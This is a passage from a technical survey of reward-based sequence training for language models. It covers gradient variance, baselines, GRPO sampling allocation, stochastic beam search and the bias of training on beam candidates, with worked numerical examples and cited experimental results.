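Like MIXER, almost all of these systems start from a model already trained by cross-entropy. Edunov and colleagues trained on single tokens for 200 passes through the data, then on sequence rewards for 10 to 20. Shen and colleagues note that minimum risk training can start from random parameters but then takes much longer to converge. Prabhavalkar and colleagues start from a cross-entropy model and also keep a little cross-entropy in the loss throughout. Tan and colleagues are a partial exception, because they also trained directly from a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the recommendation task, and it improved. Their search allows only titles of real items, which probably helps because even a poor candidate is then a valid answer.

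The reward has to work on single sentences, but BLEU was designed for a whole test set. It multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference, so it is often zero for a short sentence, which may have no matching four-word run. Edunov and colleagues therefore add one to the counts for runs of two or more words. Because the reward scores single sentences and the evaluation scores a whole set, training on a metric may not give the best score on that metric. Shen and colleagues trained one model on sentence-level BLEU and another on translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. The model trained on BLEU had the better edit rate on the validation set, 53.48 against 53.83, where lower is better.

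The implementer must also decide whether to correct for length, because longer outputs are usually less probable. If two candidates have 10 and 20 tokens, and every token has a probability of 0.8, their total probabilities are 0.107 and 0.012, and the shorter one gets 90% of the weight after renormalising. Edunov and colleagues divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives both candidates equal weight. This also divides each candidate's gradient by its length, so a token in a long output counts for less than one in a short output.

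In recommendation, length normalisation does harm because it inflates the scores of long titles whose later tokens are forced. When the search is restricted to real titles, often only one continuation is possible after the first few tokens, so each remaining token has a probability of 1. A ten-token title whose first token has probability 0.1 and whose other tokens are forced has a total probability of 0.1, but a length-normalised score of 0.79. A two-token title with a total probability of 0.2 scores only 0.45. Tan and colleagues removed length normalisation from their beam search to avoid this inflation.

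Edunov and colleagues found that adding the human reference to the candidate set can destabilise training, even though it ensures that every set contains at least one good output. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly ahead, and its own candidates deteriorated. This can happen because the renormalised objective depends only on the ratios between the candidates' probabilities. Suppose the reference has probability 0.001 and two beam candidates have 0.40 and 0.25. The reference's share of the set is 0.15%. If training cuts the reference to 0.0005 and the other two to 0.0001 each, its share rises to 71%. The objective improves greatly, although the reference is now half as probable and almost all the probability has gone to outputs that nobody scored.

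If the search is rerun each time, a list of only beam candidates offers some protection against the collapse, because outputs that lose too much probability drop off and their replacements get scored. A reference added to the list stays there however improbable it becomes, but even then the collapse is not inevitable. Shen and colleagues included the reference alongside their random samples, and BLEU on their Chinese-to-English validation set rose from 30.70 to 37.34.

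## Variance: where the noise comes from and how it is reduced

REINFORCE estimates the gradient correctly on average, but each training step uses only one or a few outputs per input, so a single estimate can point in almost any direction. These errors cancel in the long run, but until then they waste training steps, and developers have to keep the learning rate small to limit the damage from an unlucky sample. Beam candidates remove this sampling noise altogether. Baselines and larger groups of samples reduce it without changing what the model learns, so they are the alternatives to compare the beam with.

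### One sample and one reward

The usual measure of the noise is the total variance, which is the squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient, averaged over samples. For a single sample with baseline $b$ it is

$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)^2\, \|\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

In the five-output example, the true gradient with respect to the logits of A to E is −0.008, +0.020, −0.033, +0.046 and −0.026. Without a baseline, no single sample gives an estimate close to this. The model produces A most often, and each sample of A gives an estimate of +0.30 for A's logit, although the true value is slightly negative. A sample of D gives +0.79 for D's logit and −0.36 for A's.

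The table breaks down the first term of the formula by output. The last two columns show the product of the output's probability, its squared advantage and the squared length of its log-probability gradient.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Squared length of $\nabla \log p$ | Contribution, no baseline | Contribution, baseline 0.519 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.0466 | 0.0001 |
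| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.766 | 0.0689 | 0.0013 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.966 | 0.0130 | 0.0069 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.026 | 0.0997 | 0.0179 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.106 | 0.0035 | 0.0090 |
| Sum | | | | 0.2318 | 0.0351 |

Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient, 0.0043, leaves a total variance of 0.227 without a baseline and 0.031 with the expected reward as baseline. Averaging $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$, so it takes about 53 samples without a baseline and 7 with one to reduce the squared error to the squared length of the true gradient.

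Most of the variance without a baseline exists only because the rewards are all positive. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the true gradient unchanged and raise the variance from 0.227 to 1.72. In this example the variance works out as

$$V(b) = 0.031 + 0.734\,(b - 0.518)^2$$

The best baseline is therefore 0.518. It differs slightly from the expected reward because it gives more weight to outputs with large log-probability gradients. The variance changes little near its minimum, so a baseline that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.002 to it, but one that is off by 0.2 roughly doubles it.

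### Long outputs, large vocabularies and rare successes

The gradient of an output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Each token's term has mean zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and the expected squared norm of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the rewards are similar in size, the gradient estimate from a 40-token sentence has roughly twice the variance of one from a 20-token sentence.

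Much of this noise is in the gradient estimates for tokens that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model writes $T$ tokens, each "a" or "b" with probability ½ and each controlled by its own logit. The reward is 1 if the first token is "a" and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is ½. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to a token's logit is +½ for "a" and −½ for "b". For the first token, the advantage and the derivative always have the same sign, so their product, the gradient estimate, is always ¼, which is the true value. For every other token, the estimate is randomly +¼ or −¼, while the true value is zero. The variance summed over all the logits is $(T-1)/16$. With 20 tokens, that is 19 times the squared length of the true gradient.

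In *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) remove this kind of noise by giving each token its own advantage. A captioning metric gives no reward until the caption is finished, so they define a token's advantage as the caption's expected score after that token minus its expected score before it. In the example, this is zero for every token except the first. The expected scores are unknown, so Gao and colleagues estimate them by completing the partial caption with either five random continuations or one greedy one. These estimates are noisy and credit can go to the wrong token, so in practice several consecutive tokens share an advantage. Sharing it across more tokens makes the difference in score more reliable but the credit less specific.

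A large vocabulary increases variance mainly by making good outputs rare. Its direct effect on the gradient is small. If $V$ tokens are equally probable, the expected squared length of one token's gradient with respect to its logits is $1 - 1/V$, which rises only from 0.5 for two tokens to 0.9999 for ten thousand. Rare successes have a larger effect. If a fraction $s$ of samples earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, the variance of a single reward divided by the square of its mean is $(1-s)/s$. This ratio is 1 when half the samples succeed and 99 when one in a hundred does. With a one-in-a-hundred success rate, a set of eight samples contains no success 92% of the time.

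### Baselines from a predictor, a greedy output and other samples

MIXER used a learned baseline, a regressor trained alongside the sequence model to predict the reward. The regressor's errors do not bias the gradient, but they increase its variance, as the formula for $V(b)$ shows. The regressor is also another model to train, and the expected reward it has to predict changes as the sequence model improves.

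*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced self-critical training, which uses the measured reward of the greedy caption as the baseline instead of a predicted reward. This requires one extra greedy pass per image.

Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioning model with each method from four random seeds and averaged the test scores. Plain REINFORCE reached a CIDEr score of 110.4, compared with 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline, so most of the gain came from having a baseline at all. The greedy baseline generally gave a lower gradient variance than the learned one, but its variance was much higher in the first pass through the data. Most sampled captions then scored far below the greedy caption, which put the baseline well above the expected reward, where variance rises steeply.

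Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for each token, obtained by completing the caption greedily from that point, and saw no significant further gain. Gao and colleagues report better captions with advantages for individual tokens or short stretches than with one advantage for the whole caption. They change the reward for each token as well as the baseline, so the two results do not directly conflict.

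A third option is the leave-one-out mean. Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, point out that a developer who draws several samples per input gets this baseline at no extra cost. With $K$ samples the estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big)\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, compared this baseline with the greedy one on image captioning, drawing five captions per image in both cases. The table gives CIDEr, which was also the reward.

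| Model | Greedy baseline | Leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|
| FC (one summary vector per image) | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in (attends to regions of a grid) | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown (attends to detected objects) | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

The advantage shrinks with more training. When Luo trained UpDown for longer with larger batches, the leave-one-out baseline averaged 127.9 over five seeds and the greedy baseline averaged 127.3, though leave-one-out was still ahead on every seed. Leave-one-out is also slightly faster because it needs no greedy decoding.

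In the five-output example, a gradient estimate from five samples has a variance of 0.0077 with the leave-one-out baseline and 0.0062 with the greedy reward of 0.5 as baseline. The greedy baseline does better here because the greedy output's reward happens to be almost exactly the expected reward. The leave-one-out baseline does better once the greedy reward is more than about 0.1 from the best baseline. In captioning, the greedy output usually scores well above the average sample, which probably explains Luo's results.

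A sampled baseline works less well when it uses too few samples. When Luo replaced the greedy caption with a single random one as the baseline, UpDown's CIDEr score fell from 122.7 to 122.1. The same substitution in the five-output example raises the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.031 to 0.056, because the baseline is now noisy too.

Luo also measured the variance directly. After each pass through the data, he ran the saved model over the training set, computed the variance of each parameter's gradient across batches, and averaged over the parameters. The leave-one-out baseline always gave the lower variance. Each batch contains different images, so this measurement includes the variation between images, which no baseline can remove. It therefore understates the relative reduction in sampling noise.

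### Groups, standard deviations and where to spend the samples

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales the gradient for an input without reducing its noise relative to its size. On a hard question where one answer out of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division multiplies the update by about three and raises the correct answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. On a medium question where four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the update doubles and the advantages go from ±0.5 to ±1.

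When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the input contributes nothing.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes four recent variants of GRPO that deal with the noise in these group statistics. Dr. GRPO (2025) drops the standard deviation because it biases training according to question difficulty. MC-GRPO (2026) subtracts the median instead of the mean, which makes the baseline less sensitive to one extreme reward in a small group. KRPO (2025) tracks the mean and variance with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. MS-GRPO (2025) splits each group into subgroups, computes advantages within each and combines them.

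Moradi Kalarde and colleagues vary the number of samples per input instead of changing the advantages, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. The language model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A fixed group of eight often yields no signal on such questions, while two or three attempts at an easier one may already include both a right and a wrong answer.

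AdaRoll-GRPO fixes the total number of samples in a batch and chooses one question at a time for the next sample, aiming to make the smallest reward variance in the batch as large as possible. For each question, it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates this distribution after each attempt. After two failures, the estimated chance of success is one in four. In the paper's illustration, four questions share 16 samples. Two questions produce mixed results after two samples each, and the other two receive five and seven samples.

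The rule comes from a table that the developer computes once, before training, so using it takes almost no compute. But the table grows exponentially with the number of questions that share a budget, which limits the method to small batches.

With the same total number of samples, AdaRoll-GRPO raised test accuracy in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three versions of GRPO. The gains ranged from 0.15 points (77.79% to 77.94% for Qwen 2 Math 1.5B on grade-school problems) to more than 11 points (66.47% to 77.65% for Gemma 3 4B on commonsense questions). They tended to be larger on datasets where difficulty varied more.

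These gains come with a drawback: when the number of samples depends on the rewards so far, the group mean is a biased estimate of the success rate. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time and sampling stops at the first correct answer, the share of correct answers in the group averages 0.69 instead of 0.5. The accuracy figures suggest that getting some signal from more questions outweighs this bias.

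### What beam candidates do to the noise

Beam search has no sampling variance because it returns the same list every time for a given input and set of parameters. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) chose beam candidates partly for this reason in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, where they trained a model to write questions about a passage. They could not raise the rewards at all with random samples, and suggest that random sampling may add variance to the gradient and be worse at finding the model's most probable outputs.

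Yuan and colleagues did not measure the variance, so their failure with random samples is only indirect evidence. They also standardised each reward with a running mean and standard deviation over all of training. This removes the variance that comes from the general level of the rewards but, unlike a leave-one-out mean, does not adjust for the difficulty of each passage. Random samples might have worked with better baselines.

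Two other sources of fluctuation survive under beam search. One is the choice of inputs for each batch. If a batch contains $B$ inputs with $n$ samples each, the variance of its average gradient is approximately

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(V_{\text{inputs}} + \frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{n}\Big)$$

where $V_{\text{inputs}}$ is how much the true gradient varies from one input to another and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is the variance of one sample for a fixed input. Beam search removes only the second term, and how much that helps depends on the size of the first. Suppose that $V_{\text{inputs}}$ is 0.0043, the squared length of the gradient in the example, and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is 0.031. With one sample per input, sampling causes 88% of the variance. With eight, it causes less than half.

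The other source of noise is the makeup of the list, which can change abruptly as the parameters change. In the five-output example with $k = 2$, if A stays at 0.40 and the probabilities of B and C are changed to just above and just below 0.20, the beam contains A and B. Since B has the higher reward, the renormalised update is −0.022 for A and +0.022 for B. If C's probability then rises slightly above B's, the beam contains A and C. A now has the higher reward, so the update is +0.044 for A and −0.044 for C. A tiny change in the parameters has reversed the direction of A's update, whereas with random samples the average update would hardly have changed.

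Although not random, such jumps affect training much as noise does, because successive training steps can change the model in different directions for reasons unrelated to the rewards. The jumps can happen at any token, since beam search discards partial outputs at every decoding step.

The beam's remaining error is bias, because the search never scores most of the possible outputs. To compare bias and variance on the same scale, the table gives each method's average squared distance from the true gradient in the original five-output example.

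| Method | Outputs scored | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no baseline | 1 | 0.227 |
| One sample, expected reward as baseline | 1 | 0.031 |
| Two samples, leave-one-out | 2 | 0.030 |
| Five samples, leave-one-out | 5 | 0.0077 |
| Eight samples, leave-one-out | 8 | 0.0044 |
| Beam of two, renormalised | 2 | 0.0041 |
| No update at all | 0 | 0.0043 |

The beam of two is as accurate as about eight random samples with an ideal baseline, but this accuracy is low, since making no update at all would be almost as accurate. Unlike a zero update, the beam's update has a cosine of 0.30 with the true gradient, so a small step along it raises the expected reward.

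The comparison also covers only one input. Sampling errors on different inputs are independent, so they cancel as the batch grows. With one sample per input and an ideal baseline, a batch of 64 inputs like this one has a sampling variance of 0.0005. The beam's errors cancel only to the extent that their directions differ across inputs. If they all point the same way, the squared error stays at 0.0041 at any batch size. Beam candidates therefore look best when batches are small and each sample takes a lot of compute.

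A wider beam reduces the error. In the example, the error falls to 0.0030 with three candidates, 0.0009 with four and zero with five, at which point the list contains every output the model can produce. A real model has far too many possible outputs for any beam to contain nearly all of them, but the list can still hold most of the probability if the model's distribution is sharply peaked.

### Drawing distinct samples at random

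Apart from its lack of noise, beam search's one clear advantage over ordinary sampling is that it never scores the same output twice. Two random samples from the five-output model are identical 27% of the time, and the leave-one-out update is then zero. Sampling without replacement also avoids duplicates, but it keeps the choice of outputs random, so the estimate can be corrected for how they were chosen.

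We can draw distinct samples by giving each output a random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate is the output's probability, so more probable outputs tend to have shorter waits. The output with the shortest wait is an ordinary sample from the model. Because exponential waiting times are memoryless, the next shortest is a sample from the remaining outputs, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and so on. The outputs with the $k$ shortest waits are therefore $k$ samples without replacement.

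Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, use the same idea in logarithms. Minus the logarithm of the wait equals the output's log-probability plus random noise:

$$\log p_i + G_i, \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log U_i)$$

Here $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $G_i$ follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Taking the $k$ highest scores is the Gumbel-top-k trick. The probability of drawing outputs $i_1, \dots, i_k$ in that order is

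$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p_{i_j}}{1 - \sum_{l<j} p_{i_l}}$$

In the five-output example, A followed by B has probability 0.40 × 0.25/0.60 = 0.167, and B followed by A has probability 0.25 × 0.40/0.75 = 0.133. A and B, the two outputs that beam search always picks, therefore come up together 30% of the time.

A sequence model has too many outputs to give each one a wait. Stochastic beam search gets round this with another property of exponential waits: the shortest wait among all outputs that begin with the same tokens is also exponential, and its rate is the probability of that shared beginning. The search can therefore assign waits to partial outputs and work forwards. At each step it does the following:

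1. Draw a fresh wait for every one-token extension of a partial output, at a rate equal to the extension's probability.
2. Shift the waits of all extensions of that partial output by the same amount, so that the shortest equals the wait of the partial output itself.
3. Pool the extensions of all partial outputs and keep the $k$ with the shortest waits.

In the weather example, the first word is "it", "rain" or "heavy" with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the empty output has a wait of 0.8 and the fresh waits for the three words are 1.5, 2.1 and 4.0. Shifting the fresh waits by −0.7 gives 0.8, 1.4 and 3.3, so with $k = 2$ the search drops "heavy". No output beginning with "heavy" could be among the two with the shortest waits, because they all have waits of at least 3.3, and at least one output beginning with "it" and one beginning with "rain" have shorter waits.

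Ordinary beam search lacks this guarantee, and in the same example it discarded "heavy", which led to the most probable output. Stochastic beam search always returns an exact sample without replacement in a single pass, and the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to $k$ and to the length of the output. Drawing ordinary samples and rejecting duplicates can take a great many draws when a few outputs hold most of the probability.

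### Correcting for how the samples were drawn

Sampling without replacement over-represents improbable outputs. In the five-output model, A is five times as probable as E, but with two draws A appears 69% of the time and E 19%, a ratio of less than four to one. Giving each drawn output equal weight would therefore bias the estimate.

The standard correction in survey statistics is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each output's probability by its inclusion probability $\pi_i$, the chance that the sample contains it:

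$$\hat{J} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}\, r_i$$

Output $i$ appears in the sample $S$ with probability $\pi_i$ and gets weight $p_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so its average weight over all samples, counting zero when it is absent, is $p_i$. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.40/0.69 = 0.58 and E gets 0.08/0.19 = 0.43. The argument requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary beam list, where outputs outside the list have $\pi_i = 0$.

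The inclusion probabilities $\pi_i$ are hard to compute for long sequences, so Kool and colleagues use the $(k+1)$th shortest wait, $\tau$, as a cut-off. An output with probability $p_i$ has a wait below a fixed $\tau$ with probability $1 - e^{-p_i \tau}$. Replacing $\pi_i$ with this probability also gives an unbiased estimate, even though $\tau$ is random. In practice the estimate had a high variance. Dividing it by the sum of the weights lowered the variance considerably but introduced a bias that disappears as $k$ grows.

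They tested both versions by estimating the expected BLEU of an English-to-French translation model on three sentences, repeating each estimate 100 times with up to 250 samples. They also varied the temperature; lower temperatures put more probability on the most likely tokens. At temperatures of 0.05 to 0.2, the rescaled estimator had significantly lower variance than ordinary sampling and no visible bias. At 0.5, the two were about equal, because ordinary sampling from a flatter distribution produces few duplicates to avoid.

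The same three authors later found an estimator that is unbiased without the high variance. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, start from the fact that the first output drawn is always an ordinary sample, so its reward alone is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward. Using only one output wastes the rest. Their unordered-set estimator forgets the order of the draws and averages over which output could have come first:

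$$\hat{J} = \sum_{i \in S} P(i \text{ came first} \mid S)\; r_i, \qquad P(i \text{ came first} \mid S) = p_i\, \frac{P_{-i}(S \setminus \{i\})}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability of drawing the set $S$ in any order, and $P_{-i}(S \setminus \{i\})$ is the probability of drawing the rest of the set from a model with $i$ removed. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, replacing a random quantity with its average given what is known does not change its mean and cannot increase its variance.

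For the gradient, Kool and colleagues multiply each term by $\nabla \log p_i$ and subtract a baseline built from the other outputs in the set, with weights that allow for the draws not being independent. For two outputs $i$ and $j$, their formula reduces to

$$g = \frac{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}{2 - p_i - p_j}\,(r_i - r_j)\,\big(\nabla \log p_i - \nabla \log p_j\big)$$

In this case it is easy to see why the weighting removes the bias. The probability of drawing the pair is

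$$P(\{i,j\}) = p_i\, p_j\, \frac{2 - p_i - p_j}{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}$$

The fraction in $g$ is the reciprocal of the fraction in $P(\{i,j\})$, so each pair has an expected weight of $p_i p_j$. Summing $p_i p_j (r_i - r_j)(\nabla \log p_i - \nabla \log p_j)$ over all pairs gives the true gradient of expected reward.

In the five-output example, this estimator has a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.030 for two ordinary samples with the leave-one-out baseline. The size of the reduction depends on how peaked the output distribution is. When every output has a tiny probability, the fraction in $g$ approaches ½, and the formula becomes the leave-one-out estimate for two ordinary samples.

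For a model that spreads its probability thinly over many outputs, a baseline reduces variance far more than avoiding duplicate samples does. Kool and colleagues trained an image model with a layer of discrete codes and compared the variance of several gradient estimators, using four samples each. With 100 possible codes, the logarithm of the variance was 6.29 for distinct samples and 6.65 for ordinary samples with a leave-one-out baseline. If the logarithms are natural, distinct samples gave about 30% less variance. With $10^{20}$ possible codes, the figures were nearly equal, at 7.05 and 7.06. In that larger setting, adding a baseline to another estimator lowered its log variance from 13.77 to 8.44.

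Kool and colleagues show that the unordered-set estimator differs from minimum risk training only in how it weights the terms. For A and B, both methods shift the logits in the same directions, minimum risk training by 0.024 and the unordered-set estimator by 0.033. The unordered-set estimator's unbiased weights would not remove the bias of a beam-search list, because they rely on C, D and E appearing in other draws.

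Kool and colleagues trained a model to find short routes through 20 locations, scoring each route by its length. With the same number of samples, the model learned faster with their estimator than with ordinary samples and a leave-one-out baseline, or with a greedy baseline. Minimum risk training did about as well as their estimator, including the version with ordinary beam search, so the beam's bias did no visible harm on this task. Route length was also exactly what they wanted to minimise, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward is imperfect.

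The sum-and-sample estimator combines a fixed list with a random draw. For any set of outputs $C$ chosen in advance, with total probability $p(C)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \sum_{i \in C} p_i\, r_i + \big(1 - p(C)\big)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \notin C}[r(y)]$$

The developer computes the first part exactly and estimates the second from samples drawn outside the set $C$, which can be a beam-search list. If the list is A and B, one further sample is drawn from C, D and E, and the baseline is the expected reward, the gradient estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 0.008, compared with 0.010 for three ordinary samples with the same baseline. The gain disappears when the list covers little of the model's probability, because nearly all the weight then falls on the random sample.

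### Conditional Poisson beams

Meister, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search*, stay closer to the original beam search. Beam search can be seen as choosing, at each step, the set of $k$ partial outputs with the largest product of probabilities. Meister and colleagues draw the set at random instead, with a probability proportional to a product of weights:

$$Q(S) \propto \prod_{i \in S} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

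If we treat the five outputs as the options at a single step, this rule picks A and B together 33% of the time. Raising the weights to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is now a temperature below 1, makes the choice less random. At $\tau = 0.25$ the chance of picking A and B is 89%, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the method becomes ordinary beam search. There are too many possible sets to list, but a simple recurrence adds up their weights in time proportional to $k$ times the number of options.

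The correction divides by each output's inclusion probability. A complete output survives only if its beginning is drawn at every step, so this probability is a sum over all the sequences of beams that could have contained the output. Meister and colleagues can't compute the sum, so they estimate it by rerunning the search several times with the output forced to stay on the beam, and averaging the product of its chances of selection at each step. This average is unbiased, but dividing by it introduces bias. The result is still consistent, meaning that the error disappears as the number of reruns grows.

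Improbable outputs are a particular problem, because a small error in a small inclusion probability produces a large error in its inverse. Kool and colleagues warned in 2019 about searches that make a fresh draw at every step. An improbable beginning then needs a favourable draw each time, so it reaches the final list much less often than it would if outputs were sampled according to the model's probabilities. Stochastic beam search carries the waiting time over from step to step, so an improbable beginning needs only one favourable draw.

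Despite this, conditional Poisson beams gave better estimates of expected BLEU for translation models than stochastic beam search did, and Meister and colleagues report the same for the entropy of the model's outputs. The advantage over ordinary sampling was clearest with few samples and low temperatures. These experiments used the method only to estimate averages for trained models, not to train one.

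## Bias: what is lost when only the top candidates count

The corrections for randomised beams work because every output has some chance of selection. Ordinary beam search gives most outputs no chance, so training on its candidates maximises an average reward over the list instead of the expected reward over everything the model can produce. The gap between the two depends on how much probability the missing outputs hold and how much their rewards differ from those of the listed candidates.

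### A bound on the gap

Write $P$ for the coverage of a beam list, meaning the total probability of the outputs on it. Let $J_B$ be the average reward on the list, weighted by renormalised probability, and $J_{\text{out}}$ the corresponding average for all outputs off the list. The expected reward $J$ is a mixture of the two:

$$J = P\, J_B + (1-P)\, J_{\text{out}}$$

Subtracting both sides from $J_B$ gives

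$$J_B - J = (1-P)\,(J_B - J_{\text{out}})$$

Two averages of the same reward can't differ by more than the reward's range, so

$$|J_B - J| \;\le\; (1-P)\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

In the five-output example with $k = 2$, the list covers 0.65 of the probability and has an average reward of 0.538, while the other three outputs average 0.483. The list's average is 0.019 higher than the average over all five outputs, far below the bound of 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. The captioning rule adds a second error because it also ignores the probabilities within the list, which gives an average of 0.55.

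A small gap in average reward can hide a large gap in the gradient, which is what training follows. Differentiating the mixture gives

$$\nabla J = P\,\nabla J_B \;+\; (1-P)\,\nabla J_{\text{out}} \;+\; (J_B - J_{\text{out}})\,\nabla P$$

The first term moves probability among the candidates, the second moves it among the outputs not on the list, and the third moves it between the two groups. Minimum risk training uses only the first term. The table shows the three terms for the logits in the example, rounded.

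| Term | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the candidates | −0.015 | +0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Among the other outputs | 0 | 0 | −0.027 | +0.050 | −0.023 |
| Between the two groups | +0.008 | +0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| Full gradient | −0.008 | +0.020 | −0.033 | +0.046 | −0.026 |

Most of the true gradient comes from outputs that the beam never scores, mainly D. Missing D happens to help here because it has a high proxy reward but low true quality. If D's true quality matched its proxy reward, the beam would miss the best output.

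The two missing terms also shrink as coverage grows. If no log-probability gradient is longer than $G$, the combined length of the two terms is at most $2(1-P)\,G\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$. The update is therefore nearly correct when coverage is high, up to a factor of $P$ in its size, but this bound doesn't rule out a large error at low coverage.

### How much probability a beam covers

For translation, coverage is low. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) measured it for an English-to-French model. On held-out sentences, a beam of 5 covered 14.6% of the model's probability on average, and a beam of 200 covered 22.4%. Even 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9%. On 500 test-set sentences, coverage was 4.7% with a beam of 5 and 11.1% with a beam of 200. At 4.7% coverage and with a reward between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap is 0.953, only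 slightly below the largest possible gap of 1.

Individual sentences vary widely around these averages. For about a tenth of the held-out sentences, mostly very short ones, a beam of 200 held nearly all the probability. Ott and colleagues report similar results for models trained with sequence-level losses, so training on a sequence-level reward does not by itself concentrate the distribution enough to solve the problem.

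Low coverage depends more on the task than on the search. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same network architecture. Most sentences have many reasonable translations, but a sentence with a grammatical error usually has few reasonable corrections. In error correction, the single most probable output held 40% of the probability on average, and a beam of 10 covered more than half for about three quarters of the sentences in one test set. In translation, beams covered half the probability for a tiny fraction of sentences. Within each task, coverage fell as sentences got longer and as human references differed more.

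Stahlberg and colleagues also built an exact search for the $n$ most probable outputs, which gives the highest possible coverage for a list of $n$. With 100 candidates, beam search came within 0.001 of that limit for every model except the Finnish-to-English one. For translation, even a beam of 500 missed the single most probable output for more than 20% of sentences. Beam search often misses the top output, but the outputs it finds instead are together almost as probable. A better search would barely reduce the bias, because the distribution is so flat that no short list can cover much of it.

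In a flat distribution, an output's rank is also a poor guide to its quality. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most likely translations hold so little probability that the top one is essentially arbitrary. Data from Ott and colleagues suggest a more favourable view of the beam. They collected ten extra human translations for each of the 500 test sentences and scored every candidate by its BLEU against the closest one. Candidates from a beam of 5 averaged 65.7, and 200 random samples averaged 39.1. The average over random samples estimates the expected reward, so with this BLEU score as the reward, the beam's average was about 27 points higher than that of the full distribution.

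This gap may matter less if the deployed system uses beam search. A translation service that decodes this way never shows its users a random sample, so the average quality of the beam may be closer to what its developers want to improve than the expected reward is. The gap matters more if the deployed system samples its outputs, or if better outputs exist that the beam does not reach.

### How alike the candidates are

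Beam candidates also resemble one another. Ott and colleagues counted how many of the ten human translations were the closest match for at least one candidate:

| Candidates | Probability covered | Average BLEU against closest reference | References matched (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 5 | 4.7% | 65.7 | 1.9 |
| Beam of 200 | 11.1% | 56.4 | 5.0 |
| 200 random samples | 6.7% | 39.1 | 7.4 |

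The beam of 200 held more total probability than the 200 samples but matched fewer of the human translations of the sentence. Training on the beam therefore mostly compares the rewards of small variations on one or two phrasings. The model can learn which variation is better, but gets little information about whether a very different phrasing would be better still.

Beam search also distorts word frequencies in the output by overusing common words. In one experiment, two substitutes for a word appeared in the training data at known rates. Beam search exaggerated the share of the more frequent substitute, while random samples reproduced the rates closely.

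### How an output gets into the beam

A good output that is not on the candidate list gets no credit, however high its reward would be. It can still get onto the list if its own probability rises through the parameters it shares with the candidates, or if the probabilities of the candidates above it fall.

The five-output example has no shared parameters, so it isolates the second way. Under minimum risk training with $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 1, A loses probability to B for about 46 updates, until C overtakes A and joins the beam. C's reward is low, so C loses probability too, and A and C alternate in the beam as both decline. After roughly 70 updates both have fallen below D, which is scored for the first time and starts to rise. With the full gradient, D's logit rises from the first update.

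In this example, only two outputs had to fall before D could enter. In translation, thousands of near-copies of the current candidates can rank above a missing output. That is too many to expect them all to fall, so the missing output can realistically enter only if updates to shared parameters raise its probability. This can happen when it shares features with a rewarded candidate. If the reward favours "rain falls heavily" over "it rains heavily", the update may also raise other sentences that begin with "rain". Shared parameters are unlikely to help an output whose first token is improbable and appears in none of the candidates, because beam search discards that output at the first step.

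### Programs that are right by accident

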